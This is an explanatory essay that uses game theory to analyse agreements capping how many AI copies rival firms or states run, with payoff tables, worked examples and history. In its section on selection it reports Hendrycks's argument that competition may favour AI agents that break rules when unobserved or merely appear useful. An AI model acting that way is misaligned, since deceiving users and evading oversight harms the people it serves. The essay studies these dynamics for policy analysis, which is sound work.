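# The game theory of caps on the number of AI copies

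## What a cap on AI copies would limit, and why one might be wanted

A cap on AI copies is a limit, agreed between rival firms or states, on how many copies of their AI systems they may run. A copy is one running instance of a system. A developer trains a model once and stores it as a file of numbers. It can then run that file on as many machines as it owns or rents, with each instance working on its own task. A cap resembles arms control, in which states accept ceilings on missiles or warheads, and it has the same problem: each party may do best if it exceeds the ceiling while the others stay below it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out when this is true.

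### Copies and their present numbers

The number of AI copies running at once is already large. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (programs in which a model works through a task over many steps) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Both figures cover only work inside Anthropic, so they leave out the copies that answer its customers.

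The following month OpenAI, a rival developer, put roughly 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Its executives said this cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). All the agents ran on one model that the public cannot use, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related, easier problem, and that the 10,000 then ran for 88 hours and produced around 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

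Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, so each agent wrote roughly 40 tokens a second on average. If "millions" means less than ten million dollars, an hour of one agent's work cost less than twelve dollars. Nobody had independently verified the proof when International Business Times wrote about it. But whether or not the proof holds, a company raised the number of copies on a line of work about a hundredfold within days, and it could lower the number again as soon as the work ended.

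Copying a finished AI model needs hardware and very little else. Building a warhead takes fissile material, specialised plants and years of work, and the finished warhead costs money to keep. Training a new model is also slow, often taking months and requiring a large cluster of chips, a great deal of data and skilled staff. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a philosophical paper on the moral claims that artificial minds might have, write that one of the most basic features of software is that it can be copied exactly, quickly and easily, provided that hardware is available. They add that manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as its output pays for making it.

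Copying is also easy to undo. An operator can shut down ten thousand instances and lose little beyond their unfinished work, because it can restart them from the stored model the next morning. A party that has exceeded a treaty's limit can therefore easily come back under it, which makes forgiveness practical, but it can exceed the limit again just as easily. It also keeps whatever the copies produced in the meantime, such as a chip design or a better model, so a short breach can bring a permanent gain.

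A cap on AI copies costs firms income every day they comply, because a firm earns money from a copy for every hour it runs. States get deterrence from warheads without ever using them, so a cap on warheads saves them money. A cap on copies is therefore harder to keep than most arms control agreements, even leaving aside what a rival might do with a lead.

### Ways of writing the limit

The simplest cap limits how many copies each firm or country may run at once. It can be hard to decide whose copies they are. An American developer's model may run for a German bank on a third company's servers, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download doesn't know how many people are running it. A cap between states can assign copies by territory. A cap between firms has to specify whether a developer's total includes the copies its customers run, which may be most of them.

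A cap could instead apply to each model line, meaning a model and the versions derived from it. This would keep any single system from using up the world's computing capacity, and it would suit people who worry about thousands of identical agents sharing one flaw. But a developer that reached the limit on one line could evade the cap by altering the model slightly and calling the result a new line. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define how much alteration makes a new line, and nobody has a good measure of that.

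The remaining option is to limit hardware as a proxy for limiting copies. Few companies make chips, and inspectors can count them. But the number of copies a chip can support keeps changing. If engineers find a way to run a model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies without anyone violating the limit. The parties would have to tighten the hardware limit regularly to keep the number of copies constant, and negotiate each change.

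Whichever route the parties choose, they still have to define what counts as one copy, and the definition has to account for speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that running a digital mind twice as fast would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human. An actor with spare chips and a limit of 10,000 copies could therefore run them all at double speed and get close to the work of 20,000. Copies are also hard to count because one program on one server commonly handles many conversations at once, agents start helper agents that run for a few seconds, and some instances spend most of their time waiting for a person to reply. Counting all of these as equal would be absurd, and weighting them requires a formula that every party accepts.

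Shulman and Bostrom note in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new individual or another instance of the same one. The answer matters a good deal for the rights of digital minds, if such minds ever have any. A cap can avoid the question because rivals fear the work that each other's copies do, and two instances do the work of two whether or not they are the same individual. For the same reason, tokens produced per day may be a better unit for a cap than the number of copies, and using it would close the loophole of running each copy faster. But the treaty would then limit output, which firms may find much harder to accept than a limit on machines.

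A developer can at least measure its own activity. According to Mint, Anthropic said that every action of its internal agents passes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect, and that it analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. It is unclear whether a rival could check or trust such a count.

### Proposals that come close

Several existing proposals address copying without limiting the number of copies. The best known comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in 2024, the participants agreed on red lines, one of which is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule concerns who starts a copy, so a firm whose staff approve a million copies complies with it, while an AI system that makes a single copy by itself violates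 it. A numerical cap would prohibit the million copies and allow the single one.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of AI systems far more capable than people, published a draft international agreement that would limit the computation used in training and gather AI chips in facilities open to monitoring. The agreement includes a register of chips, which a copy cap enforced through hardware would also need. But it aims to stop anyone from building more dangerous models, and a state could comply while running enormous numbers of copies of existing models. Caps on training computation in general have this gap, because they limit which models can be built but not how many copies of a permitted model can run.

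Calls to slow down have the same gap. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the executives who urged a slower pace, though they disagreed on how to achieve it. They were talking about the development of new models, not the number of copies running. Anthropic's decision to publish its number of running agents, among other figures it plans to release regularly, arguably does more to prepare for a copy cap, because parties cannot negotiate a ceiling on something that none of them reports. The company set no limit on that number.

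Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, come closest to calling for a limit on the number of copies itself. They hold that the reproduction of AI systems needs regulation, for reasons that have little to do with rivalry between firms. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either restrict their production or give up one person, one vote. A state that guarantees everyone an income cannot keep that promise if claimants can multiply at will. And a firm that creates minds for profit may not care whether their lives are worth living. These arguments assume digital minds with votes, incomes or welfare, so they concern the future, and Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions tentatively, without naming a number. But they also warn that if nobody regulates the evolution of such populations, whatever reproduces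 best in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and electorates. That warning doesn't depend on digital minds having votes or welfare, and it gives rivals the strongest reason to agree on a cap.

### The argument from selection

Selection is the process by which variants that are copied more become a larger share of a population. It does not require genes or life. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three of the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection.

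Lewontin's first condition is variation, which means that individuals must differ in their traits. Exact copies of one file do not differ, but operators adapt what they run. Hendrycks imagines companies giving similar agents different goals and constraints, so that one firm tells its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught. The second condition is retention, which means that later versions resemble earlier ones. Copying a file ensures this, and so does adjusting an old model to make a new one. Even developers who train from scratch reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked last time. The last condition is differential fitness, which means that variants must spread at different rates. Firms start more instances of agents that do well, drop the ones that do badly, and imitate competitors' successes. Hendrycks points out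 that an agent can win users by being useful or by merely appearing useful.

If the conditions hold, some selection follows more or less logically, but which traits it favours is much more disputable. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. An agent that can break the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that never will, and over many contests the extra options give it an advantage. He also expects the process to be quick, because selection depends on the number of generations, and AI generations could take minutes where human ones take decades.

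The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised a similar worry about population growth in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). His main case is the upload, a computer emulation of a scanned human brain, though he says that artificial intelligences could reproduce just as quickly. Human numbers grow slowly because a couple can have about one child a year and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. A copy of an upload is an adult from the start. Bostrom thought that such a population might double in days or less, and one that doubled daily would go from one to a billion in thirty days if there were enough hardware. Hardware would soon run short, because even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would add resources only polynomially, roughly as the square of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Income per mind would then fall until it barely covered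 the cost of running that mind. Shulman and Bostrom later made the same point about wages. Competition between copies could push them down towards the cost of the machine, which may be too little for a human to live on.

In a world that crowded, small differences in efficiency decide who remains, and Bostrom describes two scenarios for what might be lost. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, such as one supplier's for arithmetic and another's for personal decisions, until there may be a vastly productive economy in which no one is conscious. In the other, the minds stay conscious but drop play, friendship, art and everything else that does not raise output. The kinds of being that we value could lose by dying out, or by surviving in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts the second as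 a disaster too, because of what those resources could have been used for. The long-run harm that every actor suffers when selection shapes AI populations in ways nobody chose can be called the selection cost. Bostrom wrote that we have no strong reason to think these outcomes are the default, or that they are not.

How much a cap would weaken selection for faster-copying variants depends on its form. A cap on the number of copies running at once need not weaken it, because the variants' shares can change while the total stays fixed. Suppose that two variants start with equal numbers, and that one doubles every three days and the other every four. After sixty days the faster has doubled twenty times and the slower fifteen, so the faster outnumbers the slower by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. Now suppose that limited hardware holds the world total at 10,000, and that operators keep starting and stopping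 copies at the same relative rates. The ratio after sixty days is still 32 to 1, or about 9,700 copies against 300. Shulman and Bostrom observe that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition, but a cap on the number running at once doesn't limit how often operators do this.

If the two variants instead belong to rival firms, each with a cap of 5,000 copies, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 whatever the growth rates. A cap for each actor thus fixes the actors' shares, although each actor can still let selection operate among its own systems. A cap for each model line keeps a successful line from crowding out the others, at least until developers split it into new lines. A ceiling on total hardware that doesn't fix shares stops the population from growing but leaves the competition for shares unchanged. A cap that fixes shares is therefore better for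 anyone who wants a cap because of selection.

Bostrom also thought that no single actor could escape the contest between actors. A country might steer the evolution of its own digital population, for instance by taxing the efficient types and subsidising the ones it values. But he thought this would not maximise the country's output, so selection would then act among countries, and powers that cared only about growth would overtake it. He added that a country that expected to lose eventually might drop its policy before any rival had passed it.

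From this he concluded that only global coordination, in the form of a singleton, could control evolution over the long run. A singleton is a world order with one independent decision-making power at its highest level, such as a world government or a stable alliance of the leading powers. He granted that a singleton has its own dangers, above all that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Hendrycks more loosely allows that unprecedented worldwide coordination could prevent competitive struggles and so thwart natural selection. A cap between rivals falls well short of a singleton, because the parties remain separate powers with nobody above them to enforce the terms, and the cap lasts only while each of them would rather keep it than break it.

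## How the payoffs decide which game is being played

Two rivals that have agreed on a cap can each keep it or break it by running more copies than it allows. Four outcomes are possible: both keep it, both break it, only the first breaks it, or only the second does. Game theorists assign each rival a payoff for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the rival likes that outcome.

The standard tool for analyzing such choices comes from John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), which assumes that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. Parties to a treaty do talk, often for years. But their promises aren't binding without an authority to enforce them, so each party still decides alone whether to start the extra copies.

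An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other, so that neither actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, illustrate this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Whichever shop one friend goes to, the other does best to join her. There are therefore two equilibria, one at each shop, and the concept alone isn't enough to predict which the friends will reach.

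An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. If it is an equilibrium for both actors to keep the cap, neither gains by breaking it while the other complies, so the cap can last without enforcement as long as each expects the other to comply. If it is an equilibrium for both to break the cap, neither gains by returning to it alone, so a cap that has collapsed will stay collapsed.

### Five games

Political scientists have described arms races and arms control with a few named games. In 1971, Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to explain why states may arm against each other even when they would all like to preserve the status quo. Each game is defined by how an actor ranks the four outcomes.

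The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of these games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it for the RAND Corporation in 1950, and credits the story to the mathematician Albert Tucker. The police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

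A cap is a prisoner's dilemma if each actor most prefers to break it alone, then for both to keep it, then for both to break it, and least prefers to keep it alone. Both breaking it is then the only equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work. Reassurance therefore cannot save such a cap, because an actor certain that its rival would keep it would still break it.

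In an assurance game, each actor's first choice is for both to keep the cap, followed by breaking it alone, both breaking it, and keeping it alone. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story told by Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag and will all eat well if everyone stays in place. If one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. In Jervis's telling, each hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so the only reason to leave is suspecting that someone else is about to. The game has two equilibria, one in which both actors keep the cap and one in which both break it. Both prefer the first, but an actor that doubts its rival has good reason to break the cap.

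Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. According to *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990), Bertrand Russell used the dare as an analogy for the arms race in 1957, and Anatol Rapoport turned it into a formal game in 1965. Each driver's best outcome is to drive straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone, and the worst is a crash. For a cap, this means that an actor prefers to break the cap if its rival keeps it, and to keep it if its rival breaks it. In each of the game's two pure-strategy equilibria, one actor breaks the cap while the other keeps it.

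Assurance and chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which both actors choose at random between keeping and breaking the cap, with odds that make the other indifferent between the two. This is a fair model of rivals who cannot tell what the other will do, though few governments or firms would adopt it as a policy.

The two remaining games get less attention because they contain no puzzle. In harmony, each actor does better by keeping the cap, whatever the other does, so they hardly need a treaty. In deadlock, each does better by breaking the cap, whatever the other does, and they prefer both breaking it to both keeping it, so a treaty can achieve nothing. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of two superpowers that would both rather race than accept arms control.

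In both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, an outside observer sees both actors defect. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that somebody who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest. Suppose that two AI companies each run as many copies as their chips allow. They may both prefer a cap that binds them both, or they may both prefer no cap. An enforced cap would make them better off in the first case and worse off in the second, and their behaviour alone will not show which case it is.

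### A small model of a cap

Nobody seems to have published a formal model of caps on the number of AI copies. Published models of AI races concern how fast or how safely rivals develop new systems. But the choice to keep or break a cap involves only a few quantities, so a small model with invented numbers can show how each affects which game the actors face.

An actor that runs copies beyond the cap gains extra output worth g. If only one actor breaks the cap, it also gains a lead worth a, such as customers won from its rival or a military advantage, and the rival loses b. Both a and b depend on how decisive a lead in copies is. Each actor bears a selection cost of H1 if one of them breaks the cap and H2 if both do, where H2 is at least as large as H1. The weight an actor gives to the selection cost, after discounting for time and doubt, is w, which ranges from 0 to 1.

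| Outcome | Payoff to the actor |
|---|---|
| Both keep | 0 |
| It breaks alone | g + a − wH1 |
| It keeps alone | −b − wH1 |
| Both break | g − wH2 |

Payoffs are measured relative to the outcome where both actors keep to the cap, so that outcome is worth 0. When both break the cap, neither gets ahead, so a and b drop out, and each actor's payoff is its extra output minus the weighted selection cost of two breaches.

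The least obvious assumption is that when one actor breaks the cap and the other keeps it, both bear the same selection cost. The reason is that AI systems can spread beyond the firm that first ran them. If one firm's unlimited copying lets deceptive variants multiply, its rival will meet them in the markets and networks that both use, however few copies the rival runs itself. Roussel and colleagues, who model a race to build AI systems far more capable than people, likewise treat losing control of such a system as a public cost that threatens both the developer and its rival. An actor that could protect itself from its rival's systems would have less to lose than this assumption implies.

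### Three tests

Suppose that the rival keeps. An actor then gets g + a − wH1 if it breaks and 0 if it keeps, so it does better to break if

g + a > wH1.

This inequality is the temptation test. Its left side is everything a party gains by being the only one to break the cap, and its right side is the harm that party does to itself by triggering selection.

Now suppose that the rival breaks. The actor gets g − wH2 if it breaks too and −b − wH1 if it keeps. Breaking is better if g − wH2 > −b − wH1, which rearranges to

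g + b > w(H2 − H1).

This is the fear test. Only the difference between the two selection costs appears on the right, because the actor has already lost wH1 to the rival's breach and cannot recover it by holding back. If it also breaches the cap, it gains the extra output, avoids falling behind, and adds only the further harm from a second breach.

Each actor prefers both keeping to both breaking if 0 > g − wH2, or

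wH2 > g.

This is the shared loss test. It holds when the extra output isn't worth the harm once both have broken the cap.

Oye attributes both prisoners' decision to inform to temptation, the hope of going free, and fear, the dread of the heaviest sentence. Jervis makes the same distinction between offensive and defensive incentives to defect. The distinction is useful because the two motives need different remedies. Good evidence that a rival is complying may lead a fearful actor to comply, but a tempted one will see it as an opportunity to defect.

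Three tests with two possible results each give eight combinations, but only five can occur. If the shared loss test fails, then g is at least wH2. Since a and b are positive and H1 is no larger than H2, g + a must then exceed wH1 and g + b must exceed w(H2 − H1). So temptation and fear always hold when shared loss does not, which rules out three combinations. Each of the other five is one of the five games.

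| Temptation | Fear | Shared loss | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | Both break |
| No | Yes | Yes | Assurance | Both keep, or both break |
| Yes | No | Yes | Chicken | One breaks and the other keeps |
| No | No | Yes | Harmony | Both keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Deadlock | Both break |

Oye defines harmony a little differently, as a preference for cooperating alone over defecting alone. This model can never meet that definition, because an actor that breaks the cap alone always ends up better off than one that keeps it alone, by g + a + b. But an actor can't choose between those two outcomes. Its own decision can only move it from both keeping the cap to breaking it alone, or from keeping it alone to both breaking it. If both moves leave it worse off, it has no reason to cheat.

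If H1, the selection cost of a single breach, rises while H2 stays the same, temptation weakens but fear grows. A lone breach becomes less attractive, but the gap between H2 and H1 shrinks, so an actor whose rival has already broken the cap gains less by holding back. Anyone who argues that even one uncapped actor would be a catastrophe therefore gives both rivals a reason not to go first, but also a reason to follow at once if the other does.

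Planners have compared outcomes in much this way, though sometimes incompletely. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off. The memorandum favoured building, but it left out the outcome in which neither side built.

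Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. A planner who leaves out that outcome can test only for fear, since the tests for temptation and shared loss both compare an outcome with mutual restraint. Britain may well have had good reason to fear a Russian railway. But the memorandum could not show whether Britain would have built had it been sure Russia would not, or whether both countries would have been better off without the two lines. An AI company that justifies its expansion only by what would happen if a competitor expanded alone leaves the same gap.

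### A worked example

Let g = 2, a = 4, b = 6, H1 = 10 and H2 = 12, in arbitrary units. With these values, falling behind hurts an actor more than getting ahead helps it, and one breach does most of the harm that two would do. The first three rows of the table use these values and vary only w. The last two rows keep g, a and b but change the selection costs.

| w | H1 | H2 | Both keep | Breaks alone | Keeps alone | Both break | Game |
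|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 0 | −4 | −16 | −10 | Assurance |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 1 | −11 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 5 | −7 | 0.8 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 2 | −10 | −12 | Chicken |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | −4 | −16 | −18 | Harmony |

At w = 1, each actor counts the selection cost in full. An actor that breaks the cap alone gains 6 in output and lead but loses 10, so it keeps the cap if it trusts its rival to do the same. If the rival breaks the cap, the actor gets −16 by keeping it and −10 by breaking it, so it breaks the cap too. The cap therefore holds if each actor expects the other to keep it.

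Setting w = 0.5 changes only the weight each actor gives the harm, which is halved. The weighted harm of a lone breach falls to 5 while the gain stays at 6, and this net gain of 1 is enough to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both actors break the cap, and each loses 4. That loss is four times the net gain from a lone breach, but in a game played only once, as Oye notes, only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the differences. The sizes do matter when the same actors play repeatedly.

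At w = 0.1 the actors hardly care about selection. Each gets 0.8 when both break the cap and 0 when both keep it, so neither wants a cap. Each still prefers that its rival keep the cap, because an actor that breaks it alone gets 5.

Fear holds in all three of these rows. The left side of the fear test is 8, and the right side is at most 2 because the second breach adds so little harm to the first. In the chicken row, the first breach harms each actor by only 4, and the second adds 10. An actor therefore benefits from breaking the cap alone, because it gains 6 and loses 4. But an actor whose rival has already broken the cap would gain 8 and lose 10 by following, so it keeps to the cap even though its rival doesn't. In the harmony row, each breach harms each actor by 10. Neither actor would break the cap first or follow a rival that did, so the cap only requires what they would do anyway.

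Two rivals could do better by taking turns breaking a cap than by both keeping it if the payoffs from defecting alone and cooperating alone average more than the payoff from mutual cooperation (a condition discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the base example g + a equals b, so the average is −wH1, which is below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 0 as long as the actors give selection any weight. At w = 0.5, for instance, 1 and −11 average −5. If b were much smaller, so that falling behind did little harm, taking turns could beat the cap, and the parties would do better to negotiate a schedule of turns.

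In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues arrive at a similar division in their model of the race to superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and the model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state has two thresholds for the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe. Above one, it would pause if its rival paused, and above the other, it would pause even if its rival raced. These thresholds correspond to the temptation and fear tests. When the loss is low for both states, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call the preemption world. When it is high for both, both pause, and for some values in between, the states are in effect playing an assurance game.

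The preemption world includes prisoner's dilemmas but is broader, because its definition does not require the states to prefer a mutual pause. The shared loss test checks for that preference. The model also has a world in which one state pauses and the other races, which looks like chicken. But this happens because the leader has room to be cautious and the laggard sees a chance to overtake, whereas the two actors in the chicken row above are identical.

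### What the model omits

Some scholars doubt that games this small are much use in international politics. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), Wagner argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem people use them to explain, and called for better models of how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority. O'Neill disputes the common belief that game theory shaped nuclear strategy. He found that, one or two cases aside, theorists did not build serious game models of strategy between states until the second half of the 1960s, by which time strategists had already settled their main tenets. The three tests are best used to check whether an argument for or against a cap is consistent, and they can't supply the values of a, b or w.

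In the model, an actor either keeps the cap or breaks it. A real actor could exceed its limit by 3 per cent or by a factor of ten, and the harm from selection may grow slowly at first and then quickly. Adding choices can change the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third move, in which defecting is no longer the best reply to every move by the other player, yet mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. A cap could likewise fail even if a full breach were not always an actor's best reply.

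The parties may also disagree about what counts as a breach. Oye observes that the choices in the classic stories are clear, since a driver either swerves or doesn't, but that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what violated détente. Similarly, a firm that leaves short-lived helper agents out of its count of copies may sincerely believe it is complying.

The model also treats everything as happening at once, although a breach earns money from its first day and the selection cost may take years to arrive. The weight w represents that delay as a single number. The model leaves out hidden action as well, but in practice an actor might break the cap secretly and enjoy the lead a for months before its rival noticed and responded. What the actor expects to happen after that affects whether it breaks the cap at all.

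The model also has only two actors, with identical payoffs. A firm with most of the world's chips and a firm with few of them are unlikely to have the same g or b, and one could face a prisoner's dilemma while the other faced an assurance game. With a dozen actors, "the rival breaks" no longer describes a single case, since three might break the cap while nine kept it. The model would then need a separate cost for every possible number of breakers instead of the two selection costs H1 and H2.

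## Prisoner's dilemma: when extra copies give a decisive lead

The argument for expecting rivals to break a cap is roughly that running more copies makes an actor more powerful, and that the lead from being the only one to break the cap is worth more to it than the long-run harm from selection, discounted for delay and uncertainty. An actor that keeps the cap while its rival expands loses heavily, and no higher authority can punish a breach. So each breaks the cap whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

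In the model, the claim about the lead corresponds to the temptation test, g + a > wH1. The claim about falling behind means that b is large in the fear test, g + b > w(H2 − H1). The conclusion that both end up worse off also requires the shared loss test, wH2 > g. This last test is easy to overlook, but if it fails, the rivals are in deadlock and lose nothing when the cap collapses.

Falling behind matters less than the argument suggests. In the example with w = 0.5, H1 = 10 and H2 = 12, an actor whose rival had broken the cap would break it too, even if it lost nothing by falling behind, because a second breach adds a weighted harm of only 1 and the extra output g is worth 2. The loss from falling behind, b, has to be large only where the second breach does most of the damage. With w = 1, H1 = 4 and H2 = 14, an actor would follow its rival only if b were above 8. The prediction therefore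 depends mainly on a, the value of the lead, which depends on how decisive extra copies are.

### How decisive a lead is

Economists often describe rivalry with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its share of a prize. Suppose that two actors run n1 and n2 copies and compete for a market or a military advantage. The share that goes to the actor with n1 copies is

n1^m / (n1^m + n2^m).

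The exponent m measures how decisive a lead in copies is. At m = 0, the number of copies makes no difference and each actor gets half the prize. At m = 1, an actor's share of the prize equals its share of the copies. When m is large, a small lead in copies wins nearly the whole prize.

Suppose the prize is worth 12, so each actor gets 6 while both keep the cap, and a lone breaker doubles its copies. The breaker's lead a is then 12 times the amount by which its share exceeds one half. The rival's loss b equals a because the prize is fixed. The table still uses g = 2, w = 0.5, H1 = 10 and H2 = 12.

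| m | Breaker's share | a and b | g + a | wH1 | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5 | Assurance |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5 | Assurance |
| 3 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The fear and shared-loss conditions hold in every row, so only the temptation condition changes. It starts to hold when a reaches 3, which gives the breaker a share of 0.75. This happens when 2^m = 3, or m is about 1.58.

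A bigger breach has the same effect as a more decisive contest. If the breaker runs ten times as many copies as its rival, the switch comes when 10^m = 3, at m of about 0.48. If it runs a hundred times as many, the switch comes at about 0.24. OpenAI made a hundredfold increase within days for its mathematics problem. These figures hold g and the selection cost fixed, but a hundredfold breach would surely raise both. Still, a cap that parties can overshoot only slightly is much safer than one they can overshoot a hundredfold.

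Whether extra copies can make the game a prisoner's dilemma depends on w, the weight on selection. No actor can win more than the whole prize, so a can never exceed 6, and a lone breach can never bring more than 8. If w is above 0.8, the weighted harm of a lone breach is more than 8, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma however decisive extra copies are. At w = 0.3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when m passes about 0.49, so even a mild advantage from extra copies is enough.

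Nobody seems to have measured m for AI copies, and it probably varies between rivalries. It should be high where customers can switch suppliers quickly, or where only the first to make a discovery profits from it. Long contracts and customers' habits would lower it.

### What copies could do for their owner

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) made an early argument that copying software emulations of human brains, which Bostrom calls uploads, could bring enormous power. He expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to further the group's aims.

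The advantage comes from workers who don't mind being deleted. An operator saves the state of an emulation at its most productive moment, rested and undistracted. For each short task, it starts a copy from that state, deletes the copy when the work is done, and runs a fresh one on the same hardware. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The operator can also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It can trust the copies without contracts or courts, because they start with the same motives and accept deletion before those motives drift.

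A government could forbid such practices, but Shulman expected that doing so would put its country at a disadvantage against others. If an economy of emulations doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their rules to avoid this, or the less regulated country might spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary.

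Growth of that kind can make a weakly decisive contest behave like a strongly decisive one. Suppose two countries start level, but one has no limits and doubles its output every four weeks, while the other has limits and doubles every eight. After 24 weeks, the first has doubled six times and the second three times, so the first country's output is eight times as large. At m = 1, an 8-to-1 lead wins 0.89 of the prize, the same share that a 2-to-1 lead wins at m = 3. But if the second country lifted its limits after four weeks, it would be behind by a factor of only 1.4.

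Shulman called his paper a very brief sketch, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Some of the argument still applies to present AI agents, since operators already start them from a stored file for one task and then stop them. But the severalfold gain comes from replacing copies, so a country could keep to a cap on the number running at once and still get nearly all of that gain. It would give up running more copies, which also requires chips it may not have.

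### The spread of farming

The spread of farming is a hard historical case for anyone who hopes that rivals will restrain themselves. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses it to illustrate how competition can take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet the early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, and Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

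Rowthorn and Seabright (2010), in *Property Rights, Warfare and the Neolithic Transition*, modelled this puzzle formally with two groups. The harm in their model comes from the effort spent on defence. A hunter-gatherer band under attack can flee into the forest, but farmers have houses, herds and stores to lose, so they build walls and patrol fields instead of growing food. Their defences also threaten the neighbours, because a walled town gives raiders a safe place to return to. Each group therefore does better by farming, whatever the other does, and both can end up eating less than before. Over a certain range, better farming technology even lowers consumption, because it draws more effort into defence.

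The archaeology fits this reasonably well. Rowthorn and Seabright note that people took up farming independently at least seven times, and that it spread across Europe at about a kilometre a year. The people of early Jericho cut a ditch thirty feet deep into rock without metal tools, which is hard to explain unless they feared attack. But the evidence that farming itself made people worse off is weaker. Signs of poor health in skeletons may reflect a shift towards cereals, which supply energy but lack some nutrients. Overhunting may already have been making life harder for foragers. And since the dating is uncertain, the bones may instead show the effects of later population growth.

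Historians also disagree about why farming spread. Heller's *Farmers, Evolution, Property Rights* quotes the archaeologist Stephen Shennan, who says it spread because farmers had more surviving children and could settle new territory. That supports Assadi's point about numbers, but it makes farming look less like a contest over a fixed prize, since the gain came partly from land that few people were using. In the model's terms, the gain was g as well as a. Popular Archaeology's *Private property, not productivity, precipitated Neolithic agricultural revolution* describes a paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* that rejects higher productivity as the reason farming began. If that is right, competition explains the spread of farming better than its origin.

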